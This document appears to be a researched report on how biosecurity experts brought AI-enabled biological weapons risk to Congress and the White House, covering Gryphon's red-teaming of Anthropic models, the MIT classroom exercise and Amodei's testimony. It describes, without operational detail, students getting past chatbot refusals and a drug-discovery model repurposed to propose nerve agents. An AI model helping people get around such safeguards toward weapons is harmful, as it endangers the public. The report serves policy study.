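# Biosecurity specialists as messengers carrying AI risk into government

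## Who are biosecurity specialists, and how did they come to work on AI?

Biosecurity is the work of preventing, detecting and responding to the deliberate misuse or accidental release of dangerous biological agents, such as the smallpox virus or anthrax bacteria. Its practitioners come from medicine, microbiology, public health, law and defence, and governments have taken their advice on biological weapons and epidemics for decades. From 2022 on, a number of them began working on the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) systems help someone cause serious biological harm, known as AI-bio risk. They raised it with the US Congress, the White House and the British government, and at meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that has banned biological weapons since 1975. People who worked on the safety of advanced AI were giving similar warnings, but most of them didn't have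 a long history of advising governments.

Definitions of "biosecurity" vary. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on risks from AI, includes natural outbreaks and threats to animals, plants and the environment. Other writers call the prevention of laboratory accidents "biosafety" and reserve "biosecurity" for deliberate misuse. In practice these categories overlap, because hospitals and disease-surveillance networks do much the same job whatever started an outbreak, and the same people tend to work on all of these threats.

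Much of the field's work concerns dual use, meaning research or technology that can be used for both good and harm. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024), a paper on how to assess AI-bio risk, says dual use is hard to govern because steps to reduce the danger would probably restrict the benefits too. When biologists learned in the 1970s to move DNA from one organism into another, some called for a moratorium, and a conference at Asilomar in California led to safety rules. In 2004 the US National Academies published the Fink report, which listed seven experimental outcomes that deserved particular concern, and in 2018 they added a framework for ranking concerns about synthetic biology. The arguments about AI that began in 2022 therefore followed about half a century of debate over dual use.

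### The profession before 2022

For most of the twentieth century, biological weapons were mainly a matter for states. *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, a November 2023 Belfer Center policy brief by Janet Egan and Eric Rosenbach, notes that Japan weaponised typhus and cholera in the Second World War, the Soviet Union stockpiled smallpox and anthrax, and the United States ran a programme until President Nixon ended it in 1969. Smaller groups also attempted biological attacks. Followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated American salad bars with *Salmonella* in 1984, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to carry out an anthrax attack in 1993.

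In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. Because the attack hit civilians, biological defence became a job for hospitals and city health departments as well as the armed forces. In 2003 the federal government introduced BioWatch, a programme that samples the air for selected biological agents. Twenty years later it was still running in about 30 American jurisdictions. The government also bought a national stockpile of smallpox vaccine. A small group of civilian specialists was already available to advise on such decisions.

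D. A. Henderson, who had directed the World Health Organization's smallpox eradication programme, founded what is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 1998, three years before the anthrax letters. The Center's *Our History* (2019) describes it as the first organisation outside government to study how vulnerable American civilians were to biological weapons. It calls Dark Winter, the Center's exercise simulating a smallpox attack on the United States, "highly influential" in the decision to buy smallpox vaccine. It also says that the health department turned two of the Center's reports into guidance for hospital grants, and that the Center's analysis helped inform the framework for BARDA, the federal agency that funds the development of medical countermeasures. The Center may overstate its own influence, but these examples show that its work with government covered vaccine purchases,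 grant conditions and the design of agencies.

The Center also kept up its contacts with legislators. Its director, Tom Inglesby, told a Senate subcommittee in *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale* (2023) that the Center had founded a bipartisan steering committee on pandemic preparedness in 2020 with members of both houses of Congress and former officials. The committee held more than 20 sessions for congressional offices in three years. Inglesby is a physician who had cared for patients with HIV and worked on the government's COVID response, and those offices already knew him when he came to speak about AI.

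Other specialists worked for the government as contractors. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm active from 2005, assessed biological risks for federal agencies. Its long-time head, Rocco Casagrande, began his public career as a United Nations weapons inspector in Iraq before the 2003 war. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank, he led the UN's biological analysis laboratories there. His colleague Mark Kazmierczak, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, assessed containment at a new federal laboratory for animal diseases, supported decisions on what drugs and supplies the Strategic National Stockpile should buy, and informed National Institutes of Health (NIH) policy on dual-use research. Deloitte, the consultancy, bought nearly all of Gryphon's assets in April 2024.

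Some specialists were government officials, with posts in the health department, the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and, at times, the White House. Some of the work required security clearances, because judgements about foreign weapons programmes rest partly on secret intelligence. For instance, the United States assesses that Russia and North Korea maintain active biological weapons programmes. An outside adviser without a clearance can read that conclusion but little of the evidence behind it.

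#### The quarrel over risky pathogen research

These ties did not prevent disputes. The sharpest one before AI was over "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists alter a virus to give it new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so they can learn which natural strains pose a threat. Critics worried that an accident or theft could start a pandemic. In 2014 the US government paused funding for selected gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The Johns Hopkins Center says it helped drive the debate that led to the pause.

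The NIH then commissioned Gryphon to weigh the risks against the benefits. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2015) presented the approach in May 2015 to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government on dual-use biology. A January 2016 presentation to the board under the same title (Casagrande, 2016) summarized the eight-month study, which included a quantitative assessment of accidents, a partly quantitative assessment of deliberate misuse, and an assessment of benefits. Gryphon estimated how much the risk changed when a laboratory worked with a modified virus instead of the natural one, but did not estimate how dangerous such laboratories were in absolute terms. Studies of AI would later make the same kind of comparison, with internet search as the baseline.

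The episode also gave specialists practice in disagreeing publicly about evidence. They had argued for years over whether anyone can "reasonably anticipate" what an experiment will produce, and they never settled the question. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) drew on the Gryphon assessment to call for more research into how laboratory accidents happen. Casagrande was still urging better laboratory safety in April 2023, in his *Testimony Before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (Casagrande, 2023). By then his firm was also testing AI systems for Anthropic.

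One idea from these years, "global catastrophic biological risks", made the later move to AI easier. The Johns Hopkins Center published what it calls the field's first working definition of the term. The Institute for Progress' *How AI Can Help Prevent Biosecurity Disasters* (2023) quotes the definition, which covers sudden and widespread disasters that national governments, international bodies and private companies together could not control. Such disasters would be far larger than an attack with a few poisoned letters, and the definition resembles how AI safety researchers were framing their own fears. The two fields also got some of their money from the same source. By May 2022, Open Philanthropy had given the Center more than $40 million, according to the EA Forum's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*. Open Philanthropy was the main funder linked to effective altruism, a movement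 that uses evidence and argument to decide where giving and careers do most good, and that ranks AI and pandemics among the gravest risks.

### From a drug-discovery program to a classroom

The first AI demonstration to draw wide official notice came from a drug company and concerned chemical weapons. In 2020 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a firm in Raleigh, North Carolina, received an invitation to speak at a conference in Switzerland on new science and weapons of mass destruction. The conference was part of a series run by the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. The organisers wanted to know how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had spent their careers trying to keep toxicity out of medicines. They later wrote that the thought of misuse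 "had never previously struck us".

For the talk, they set their own software, which normally avoids toxic molecules, to look for them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical warfare agents, and many unfamiliar molecules that the software predicted to be even more toxic. Nobody made or tested any of the substances, and Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reported that the two men, uneasy about having run the program, decided against narrowing the list.

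Urbina and Ekins published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 with two co-authors from arms control: Filippa Lentzos, a scholar of science and international security at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of the Spiez Laboratory. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called it a "wake-up call" to the drug industry. The four left out details of the method, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more.

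Officials responded quickly. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins later showed an audience his diary for the months that followed. His first contact was with White House science and national security staff, in March. In June he spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, a group of countries that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency invited him in August, and he also noted a phone call from the FBI. In October 2022 Representative Anna Eshoo wrote to the National Security Advisor and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy urging action on AI and biosecurity, according to DataGuidance's *Congresswoman Eshoo sends letter to the NSA and OSTP* (2022).

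Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies past weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that what looks possible in theory has often proved impossible in practice. She thought regulation could be premature without evidence that the technology made weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig, a computational scientist at Johns Hopkins, argued that generating so many candidates so fast could still speed up the work. Both points stand, because the experiment concerned the design of a substance, whereas the failures Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had in mind came later, when people tried to turn knowledge into a working weapon. Ekins came to doubt whether the study should have gone ahead, even though it had started the conversation he wanted.

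ChatGPT's release in November 2022 turned attention from specialised software to large language models, AI systems trained mainly on text that answer questions in words. Because anyone could use one, it became urgent to know whether such a system could help a person with no scientific training misuse biology. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had this tested in his course "Safeguarding the Future". He and his co-authors published an account of the test in June 2023, and it became the most quoted early evidence on the question.

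*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which non-scientist students and instructors asked chatbots for help causing a pandemic. No one with graduate training in the sciences took part. The participants worked in three groups of three or four, and each group had one hour and one computer for using chatbots, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing and Bard. Within the hour, the chatbots had named four viruses of concern, outlined how people obtain such agents, pointed to published laboratory methods and identified gaps in suppliers' checks. The chatbots rarely refused, and the students got past the refusals without much trouble.

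Soice and colleagues concluded from this that once scientists had credibly identified a virus able to cause a pandemic, language models would put it within reach of a great many people, including those with little laboratory experience. They called for outside experts to test models before release, for developers to remove the most dangerous publications from training data, and for universal DNA synthesis screening, in which suppliers check each order for custom DNA or RNA, and the customer placing it, before filling it. Their preliminary estimate was that removing less than 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk.

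The same paper contains most of the reasons for caution. It calls the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and says it was not a rigorous experiment. It concedes that the chatbots of the day could not walk a novice through the whole process, that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, and that the chatbots had missed an important technical obstacle. The students had also already heard experts talk about biological risk. Most importantly, there was no control group that used a search engine without a chatbot. The exercise could therefore show that chatbots supplied worrying information, but it could not measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with ordinary tools such as an internet search. Egan and Rosenbach at the Belfer Center wrote in November 2023 that it was unclear whether the language models of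 the time offered much beyond what the internet already did. Controlled experiments came later, on far more capable systems.

### Two kinds of AI system, two kinds of danger

By mid-2023, the debate had conflated programs that design molecules with chatbots that answer questions. Jonas Sandbrink, a doctoral researcher in biosecurity at Oxford whose studies Open Philanthropy funded, distinguished language models from what he named biological design tools in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). These tools are AI systems trained on biological data that propose proteins, genomes or other designs. He argued that language models mostly lower the barriers to misuse by making existing knowledge accessible to more people, while design tools mostly raise the ceiling of potential harm because they might let already skilled people make something worse than nature has produced. If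 a language model could one day operate the design tools for a beginner, the two effects would combine.

He described several ways a language model could help. It can teach beginners by fitting explanations to their level and raising points they did not know to ask about. It can also help with planning and with troubleshooting failed experiments. Later, it might run much of the scientific work itself through software and robots, which would matter because secret weapons programmes have struggled to coordinate large teams. He also worried that design tools could make weapons more predictable, which might appeal to states that had found earlier ones useless in war. Novel designs could also weaken controls that depend on lists of known agents.

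The hard question for the first class of system was how much it could help with tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If lack of that skill is the main obstacle to making biological weapons, a machine that supplies text helps little. Sandbrink distinguished several kinds of tacit knowledge. Manual skill, such as the feel for a laboratory instrument, would remain largely beyond what a chatbot could teach. But a good assistant might supply the small adjustments that experienced workers know but seldom record, since these can be put into words. It might also supply knowledge that normally emerges only when people from different specialties work together. These distinctions made the dispute easier to test, since researchers can ask which kind of skill people lack and whether AI helps with it, but they did not settle it. Sandbrink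 called the risks "still largely speculative" and asked for studies that compared AI with the internet.

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* was written after President Biden's AI order of October 2023 told the Defense Department to study the subject. It shows how far the field then was from estimating AI's effect on risk. It uses a standard method, in which an analyst lists the scenarios for an attack and gives each scenario *s* a probability of success *p* and a consequence *c*. The analyst pairs each triplet without AI, (*s*, *p*, *c*), with a triplet with AI, (*s′*, *p′*, *c′*). AI raises the risk if *p′* is greater than *p*, or *c′* is greater than *c*, and the other term does not fall by as much or more.

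The paper then divides an attack into six steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and gives illustrative ratings of each step's difficulty. Finding an idea and finding biological data rate as easy on most counts, while making and testing the agent rate as hard. A chatbot that only helps people find information therefore helps with the steps that were already easiest, so AI's effect on laboratory work matters more. According to the paper, chatbots probably raise *p* somewhat, but it finds no data showing by how much, and a risk manager cannot judge whether an increase is acceptable without knowing its size.

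Sandbrink expected AI design tools to raise the ceiling of harm. The paper treats this as unproven because ordinary laboratory methods could in principle reach the same designs after enough rounds of work, so AI might save time without changing the worst outcome. This is less reassuring than it looks, because a design that would take decades of trial and error is practically out of reach until something shortens the search. Still, the argument implies that the two sides would have to measure how many rounds of laboratory work an AI tool saves. The literature published at the time could not support a general answer.

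### The first joint meetings

While these papers circulated, organisers began to bring the two professions together. In January 2023 Helena, an organisation that runs projects on global problems, started a six-month review of biological risks and consulted nearly 100 experts. It then brought senior people from government, industry, think tanks and universities to the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Bellagio, Italy, for two and a half days. They mainly discussed AI, but also covered gain-of-function research. Mark Dybul, a physician who chaired the meeting, summarised the outcome in a statement that recommended task forces on AI at the highest level of government, mandatory DNA synthesis screening, and ways to test powerful models and perhaps control access to them. Officials took part under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not attribute it.

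Helena's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* claims that the statement influenced US executive orders on AI, Senate testimony, and reports around the UK's AI summit of November 2023. It offers no evidence beyond a mention of briefings to officials. The same page also gives a stronger account of the MIT exercise than the original report did. It says a chatbot gave "step-by-step" instructions for generating viruses, but Soice and colleagues had reported that the students ran out of time before they could ask for a walk-through. Helena added that such instructions could not yet enable an untrained person and that the students might have got as far without AI.

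The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held a larger meeting in a Washington hotel on 29 November 2023, a month after the Biden order. Its *Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio* (2023) lists 51 participants, including ten people from White House offices, nine from US departments such as Defense, Energy and Commerce, and four from the UK Cabinet Office, who joined remotely. Nine came from AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Gryphon, the RAND Corporation (a research institute with long ties to the Pentagon) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank) each sent someone. Few AI safety groups could have brought these people together within weeks of a presidential order, but the Center could, largely because of the preceding 25 years of biosecurity work.

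The agenda took its ranking of dangers from biosecurity, with pandemic pathogens at the top. The AI field contributed red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful output from a system to find its weaknesses, along with limits on computing power and the idea of a mandatory pause in development. Participants spent little time on biological design tools. The Center had expected discussion, not agreement, and the conclusions it published in December were its own. It wanted the government to bar the release of new highly capable models until independent evaluators, some with biological expertise, had tested them for pandemic risk and developers had dealt with the findings. It also asked Congress for a liability law.

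That was a lot to ask on the evidence available in 2023, and the Center partly acknowledged this. It called the risk "nascent" and said in a footnote that nobody yet knew how far language models would lower the barriers to biological weapons. It argued for acting anyway by drawing on pandemic planning, where a mistake can be impossible to reverse and waiting for proof may mean waiting for the outbreak. A reader who does not share that starting point will find the recommendations premature, much as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley did with the drug-discovery study. The Center planned to spend 2024 turning the recommendations into a draft regulatory framework and a liability proposal, and to consult the meeting's participants again.

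## How did biosecurity experts' work reach the US Congress?

In early 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, hired Gryphon Scientific to test whether its model could help someone misuse biology. In July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the results to the US Senate. Gryphon did not give senators its own account until more than four months later, when other biosecurity experts had also begun to testify about AI.

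### What Gryphon did for Anthropic

Most of what outsiders know about the method comes from the *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023), which he gave to a Senate forum that December as Gryphon's executive chair. His staff, who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity, wrote a rubric of several dozen questions about the knowledge a person would need at each stage of developing a biological weapon. They asked each question at least ten times because a language model's answers can vary, and a single try could overstate or understate what the model can do.

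The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and some critical questions nearly always. One Gryphon scientist, who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic, found that the models could help with common problems in working with the virus at a postdoctoral level. This was the sort of tacit knowledge that Sandbrink had thought a chatbot might supply.

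Gryphon also tested how fast the models were improving. With the developers' help, it used more than a dozen questions, asked 10,000 times, to test versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier. The earlier versions did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the next generation, which might arrive as soon as 2024, would make fewer of the mistakes that still limited the models. He wrote that the same study, done a year earlier, would probably have found that the risk was low.

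A comparison over time is better evidence for a forecast than a single test, but this one went back a year at most. It also measured answers to questions, and someone who gets correct answers may still fail in the laboratory. Casagrande acknowledged that red-teaming alone could not show whether the information would enable an attack, or whether a search engine or library would have supplied it just as well.

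Anthropic published its own description of the work, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, on 26 July 2023. Experts had spent more than 150 hours on the work, using a special interface that lacked the public version's monitoring and enforcement tools. The results therefore describe what the underlying model could do, and an ordinary customer would probably have got less. Anthropic reported that changes to training reduced harmful answers and that filters made it harder to extract a chain of expert-level information. It had added both to the public product.

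### Amodei before the Senate

The day before that post appeared, Amodei testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. He divided AI risks into short, medium and long term, and focused his opening remarks on the medium-term risks, which included the misuse of biology. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said that Anthropic had spent six months on an intensive study with "world-class biosecurity experts".

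He first claimed that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks, and that this helps keep people safe. He said AI systems at the time could fill in some of those steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from the trend, he said there was "a substantial risk" that in two to three years AI would fill in all the missing pieces and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks.

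The forecast in the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) applied "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Amodei left those words out of his opening remarks, so a warning about what might happen if developers did nothing sounded like a prediction of where the technology was heading regardless. He restored something like the condition at the end of the hearing, when Senator Josh Hawley asked for recommendations. Amodei said that on biological risk he would "target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024", and that he expected serious trouble if nothing was restraining the use of AI systems by then.

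The written testimony also explains why an AI company would choose biology as its main example. Amodei thought the long-term danger that a powerful AI might threaten humanity as a whole was real but too abstract for legislators to tackle directly. He proposed starting with more imminent risks "that serve as practice". Anthropic added in its post that governments already knew national security well, and that the same kind of testing should later help with problems such as deception by AI systems. The biosecurity work therefore let Anthropic use a familiar danger to introduce Congress to its less familiar concerns.

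#### How the claim travelled

Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, had read the written testimony before the hearing. In his opening statement he said that several witnesses had put the worst biological dangers two years away, and that the time "may be shorter", though Amodei had written two to three years. Later Blumenthal imagined an AI system that would develop a pandemic virus "on its own", which is a different danger from a person using AI to develop one.

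The experts' credentials impressed him. Near the end he returned to the phrase "world-class biosecurity experts" and contrasted Anthropic's approach with that of another company, which he believed had used graduate students for the same task. He asked whether the law should set qualifications for people who test AI models. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but wanted rules that could change as they learned which tests worked.

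Newspapers and broadcasters dropped some of the qualifications. Bartz's Reuters article, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, quoted Amodei as saying that AI tools could fill in some of the steps, but ended the quotation just before "albeit incompletely and unreliably". It did report his view that AI could not yet help build a biological weapon. Fox News repeated the line about world-class experts. The Washington Times (2023) wrote that AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons", presenting a substantial risk as a certainty. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) linked the biological risk to human extinction in its headline. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of both parties, was more careful in a report on AI and biology, attributing the concern about misuse to "some researchers".

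#### What listeners had to take on trust

Amodei told senators in writing that he would describe the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail", and offered private briefings to those who wanted more. He also said that Anthropic had briefed government officials and private research institutes and that all of them had found the results disquieting, a claim the public could not check. In a post the next day, Anthropic gave the number of hours spent and the general method. It also said, more plainly than Amodei had to the senators, that the effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". Anthropic added that it would be very important to run an experiment measuring how much a model speeds up harmful work compared with a search engine.

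Amodei did not name Gryphon in his speech or written testimony, and Anthropic did not name it in the post. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reported the firm's role that November, but Anthropic declined to tell Semafor more about the findings. Casagrande's December statement then added details about the size of the rubric, the repeated questions and the comparison with earlier versions.

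Even then, only a small circle had seen the questions, the share of correct answers, or how much each version improved on the last. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the questions and answers, since they would help attackers. But it did not publish overall scores either, which would have revealed much less. Other scientists therefore could not redo the extrapolation to check whether two to three years was a reasonable estimate.

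### Specialists who spoke for themselves

Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security testified to a Senate health subcommittee on 8 November 2023. The hearing was about AI in health care, which he also discussed, but he opened by asking for priority on two biological dangers. AI could make it easier to bring back viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories, and it could help create an entirely new pathogen that could start a pandemic. He said that language models and biological design tools together "could now or in the foreseeable future" be misused in these ways.

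He also presented less evidence in public than he had heard in private. He called the evidence preliminary, said that more study was clearly needed, and described early technical studies by non-governmental teams, on which he had been briefed, as "quite worrying", but he did not name the studies. In his footnotes he cited the Reuters story about Amodei's hearing and Anthropic's post to show that AI companies took the risk seriously and were working to understand it. Gryphon's work thus reached the Senate a second time, through a news report and the website of its client, Anthropic. A senator who heard both men could easily have thought their warnings were independent, although their evidence partly overlapped.

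Nine days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, Inglesby praised it as the strongest action any government had taken on the subject. But on his reading, it only required companies to report the results of any tests they chose to run on their models, and it did not settle what the government could do about a model that failed. He asked Congress to make testing compulsory, assign an agency to audit models, and have that agency report on the powers it would need, such as pausing development. He also wanted a rapid study of whether the order covered the most extreme biological risks, because he had seen earlier efforts on biological threats neglect them.

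Inglesby's first request was for mandatory DNA synthesis screening for all buyers in the United States, which was not among Amodei's recommendations. Amodei had concentrated on chips, the security of AI models, and testing. Screening controls access to physical materials, so it would still work if someone got dangerous advice from an AI system that no regulator had tested.

On 6 December 2023 Casagrande addressed a forum that Senator Chuck Schumer had convened on "doomsday scenarios". He was more alarmed than Inglesby about timing, and in one respect more than Amodei. He wrote that he was "surprised and dismayed" by how capable the models were, and that models able to give real help with misuse might already exist in 2024. He also listed more weaknesses in the evidence than Amodei had. He called it a major shortcoming of the work so far that nobody had done an experiment large enough to measure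 how much a language model would help an attacker compared with ordinary information technology. The main attempt, a planning exercise that Gryphon had run with RAND, had used only a few teams.

Casagrande also described work for Anthropic beyond testing its models. Gryphon had held a series of workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts to decide which kinds of misuse the company should train its models to refuse. Besides weapons, the experts named misuses such as damaging ecosystems and interfering with laboratories. Casagrande hoped this would keep people from taking too narrow a view of AI safety.

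These men did not speak for the whole profession. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who had already questioned the drug-discovery study, told Semafor that people imagine new technologies developing in a straight line and forget the difficulties their users face. In her view, a weapons effort needs several kinds of highly trained specialists, and an AI system cannot replace what they learn by hand. Michael Montague, a senior scholar at Inglesby's own Center, pointed out that nobody can reliably predict how a new pathogen will behave in a human population. Semafor's reporter found that AI researchers worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned such arguments. The phrase "world-class biosecurity experts" accurately described the people Anthropic had worked with, but a senator could have taken it to mean that the field agreed.

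#### A narrower warning in 2025

Two years later a second Johns Hopkins physician, Jassi Pannu, testified before the oversight subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. She had worked at Google on diagnostic tools that use AI and had treated patients through the worst of the COVID pandemic. *Testimony of Jassi Pannu, MD* (2025), dated 17 December, cites published tests that did not exist when Amodei testified. Some language models outperformed expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes questions about tacit knowledge. In another test, the best models beat most human experts at tasks such as managing robotic laboratory equipment, and the code they wrote ran in a real laboratory.

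She was equally direct that models at the time still fell short of experts on a broad set of very hard academic questions and needed a good deal of development before they could work as independent computational biologists. She said that AI "may play an increasing role" in serious biological risks "in the coming years", a much vaguer forecast than Amodei's. A good score on a virology test also shows what a model knows but not how much a beginner could do with its help.

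Pannu said that the risks of biological design tools had received less attention than those of language models. Developers often released them without basic safety checks, and experts had not agreed on which abilities were dangerous or how to test for them. But she argued that only a "narrow" set of these tools needed oversight. She asked Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, define that set, and to give it the resources to track progress in language models and automated laboratories. She also wanted controls on a small class of sensitive pathogen data, biosafety rules that cover AI-designed organisms, and a law on DNA synthesis screening.

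Her requests were more modest than Inglesby's in 2023. She did not ask for a power to stop development, and she presented each safeguard as a way of protecting useful research. She also reported that companies could voluntarily share their safety test results with the government, but no federal law required it. Congress had therefore not acted on one of Inglesby's main requests.

The mood had also changed by 2025. Blumenthal had closed the 2023 hearing by noting the "bipartisan unanimity" about the need for federal guidance. In 2025 the Republican chairman, John Joyce, a physician, praised the promise of AI in medicine and the Trump administration's efforts to keep up with it, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*. In *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, Clarke (2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat, accused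 the administration of having "decimated" the country's defences against pandemics, whether natural or created by AI. Pallone (2025), in a statement of the same title, turned to health insurance. Joyce and Clarke both treated the biological risks of AI as a proper subject for Congress but disagreed about whether the government was doing enough.

### The company's interest

Anthropic stood to gain from the warning. Saying that a product is nearly good enough to help make a weapon also implies that it is very good. The strict testing that Amodei wanted would cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one. Anthropic also sold access to a closed model, and Amodei told the subcommittee that the release of ever larger open models, which anyone can copy and run without supervision, was heading down "a very dangerous path", although he thought the open models released so far carried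 limited risk. Semafor noted that people in the industry and government had repeatedly cited the fear of biological weapons as a reason for caution about open release.

Hawley asked about money at the hearing but did not connect it to biology. In reply, Amodei confirmed that press reports of Google investing $300 million for at least a tenth of his company were broadly correct. Bengio said that defending humanity against a rogue AI would require bringing AI researchers together with experts on biological weapons, and that the organisations doing this "shouldn't be for-profit".

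There are good replies to the objection that Anthropic and Gryphon had a commercial interest in these warnings. In 2023 only a developer could let outsiders test its model with the safeguards off, so an expert who refused to work with AI companies would have learned less. Amodei also asked for measures that would hurt Anthropic, including testing by outside parties and government security experts before models were released. He wrote that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". Gryphon had built its reputation on work for federal agencies and had little reason to risk it for one client. Casagrande's statement supports that view, because he volunteered weaknesses in the evidence that a salesman would have left out.

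These replies address motive better than evidence. Even if Amodei and Casagrande were sincere, a reader can't tell how large the danger was, because the numbers stayed private. Inglesby and Pannu had no product to sell, so their agreement is some evidence that the risk deserved attention. It is weaker evidence about timing, since neither of them endorsed the two-to-three-year forecast. Anthropic itself proposed the obvious remedy in its post, which was to have new, impartial third parties carry out national security tests.

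### The forecast in 2026

Amodei's forecast period of two to three years ended in July 2026, but his prediction is hard to judge right or wrong. It concerned what AI systems would be able to do, so the absence of an attack would not refute it. It also depended on a lack of safeguards, and the leading companies added them. According to Pannu, the newest models refused to answer questions about how to design a biological weapon, obtain the materials for it, or spread it. The responses the public sees are therefore a poor guide to what the underlying models could do.

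The earliest part of the forecast looks too pessimistic. Anthropic, which made the forecast, later ran small controlled studies with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Novices who used the model got some uplift over participants who did not, but even the best plan by someone using it contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Experts who red-teamed the model came to mixed conclusions. These results count against Amodei's "some chance of 2024" and Casagrande's expectation that models in 2024 would overcome the errors he had seen. They don't settle the matter, because the studies were small and covered only one company's model.

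The warnings became stronger in June 2025, when OpenAI said that its next generation of models could significantly raise the risk of biological weapons being made, even by people with no scientific background (Fortune, 2025). A year later Amodei joined the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft's AI business in an open letter asking Congress for safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026). Anthropic's competitors had come to share its view of the danger, but they also shared some of its commercial interests, so their agreement is weaker support than the same statement from independent testers would be.

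MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed a wider group. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm by 2030 at 12% with efforts to reduce the risk, and at more than 20% without them. Catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. These estimates are judgements, and they cover more than biology. But the gap between them shows that the respondents, like Amodei in his written testimony, thought much depended on safeguards.

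Amodei was right that AI systems would soon know far more biology and that governments would have to take possible misuse seriously. He also made a stronger claim, that AI might supply every missing piece for someone without the expertise, but none of these later statements and studies demonstrates that. In September 2026, Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* described technology companies as scrambling to reduce the threat. One AI safety expert warned that "a 'Mythos' moment" for biology was still to come, referring to the Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in most software.

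## What part did RAND play in the White House's 2023 AI order?

The RAND Corporation helped the White House draft Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 while Congress was still holding hearings on AI. The order required developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government and directed several departments to study how AI could make biological weapons easier to build. RAND and its critics have since given different accounts of how much of it RAND wrote.

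### Why officials listen to RAND

RAND grew out of a research project that the US Army Air Forces set up at the end of the Second World War, and it became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Jeff Alstott, its senior information scientist, told a Senate subcommittee that RAND manages four federally funded research centres that work on national and homeland security (*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, 2023). Such centres meet long-term research needs that agencies could not meet as well with their own staff or ordinary contractors. The federal government provided $328 million of RAND's $514 million in revenue in the 2024 financial year.

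A year into his job as RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny described how RAND works with government agencies in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, an interview with the podcast host Jordan Schneider. He said most of RAND's questions come from civil servants who stay on from one administration to the next and may have spent 20 years on the same problem. RAND owns the results of its research, although the agency paying for it owns the question. About a third of the time, Matheny said, RAND persuades the agency to ask a better question. He also thought RAND probably ran more classified war games than any other institution.

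RAND's chief executive would naturally speak well of it, but classified work does require staff with security clearances, and officials can discuss secret evidence with them that they could not share with most AI safety groups. Foundations also funded RAND to study questions that no agency had commissioned. It was recruiting technology fellows who would spend about 80% of their time on research they chose themselves and the rest on analysis for policymakers, such as an assistant secretary of defence.

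### How Matheny and Alstott came to RAND

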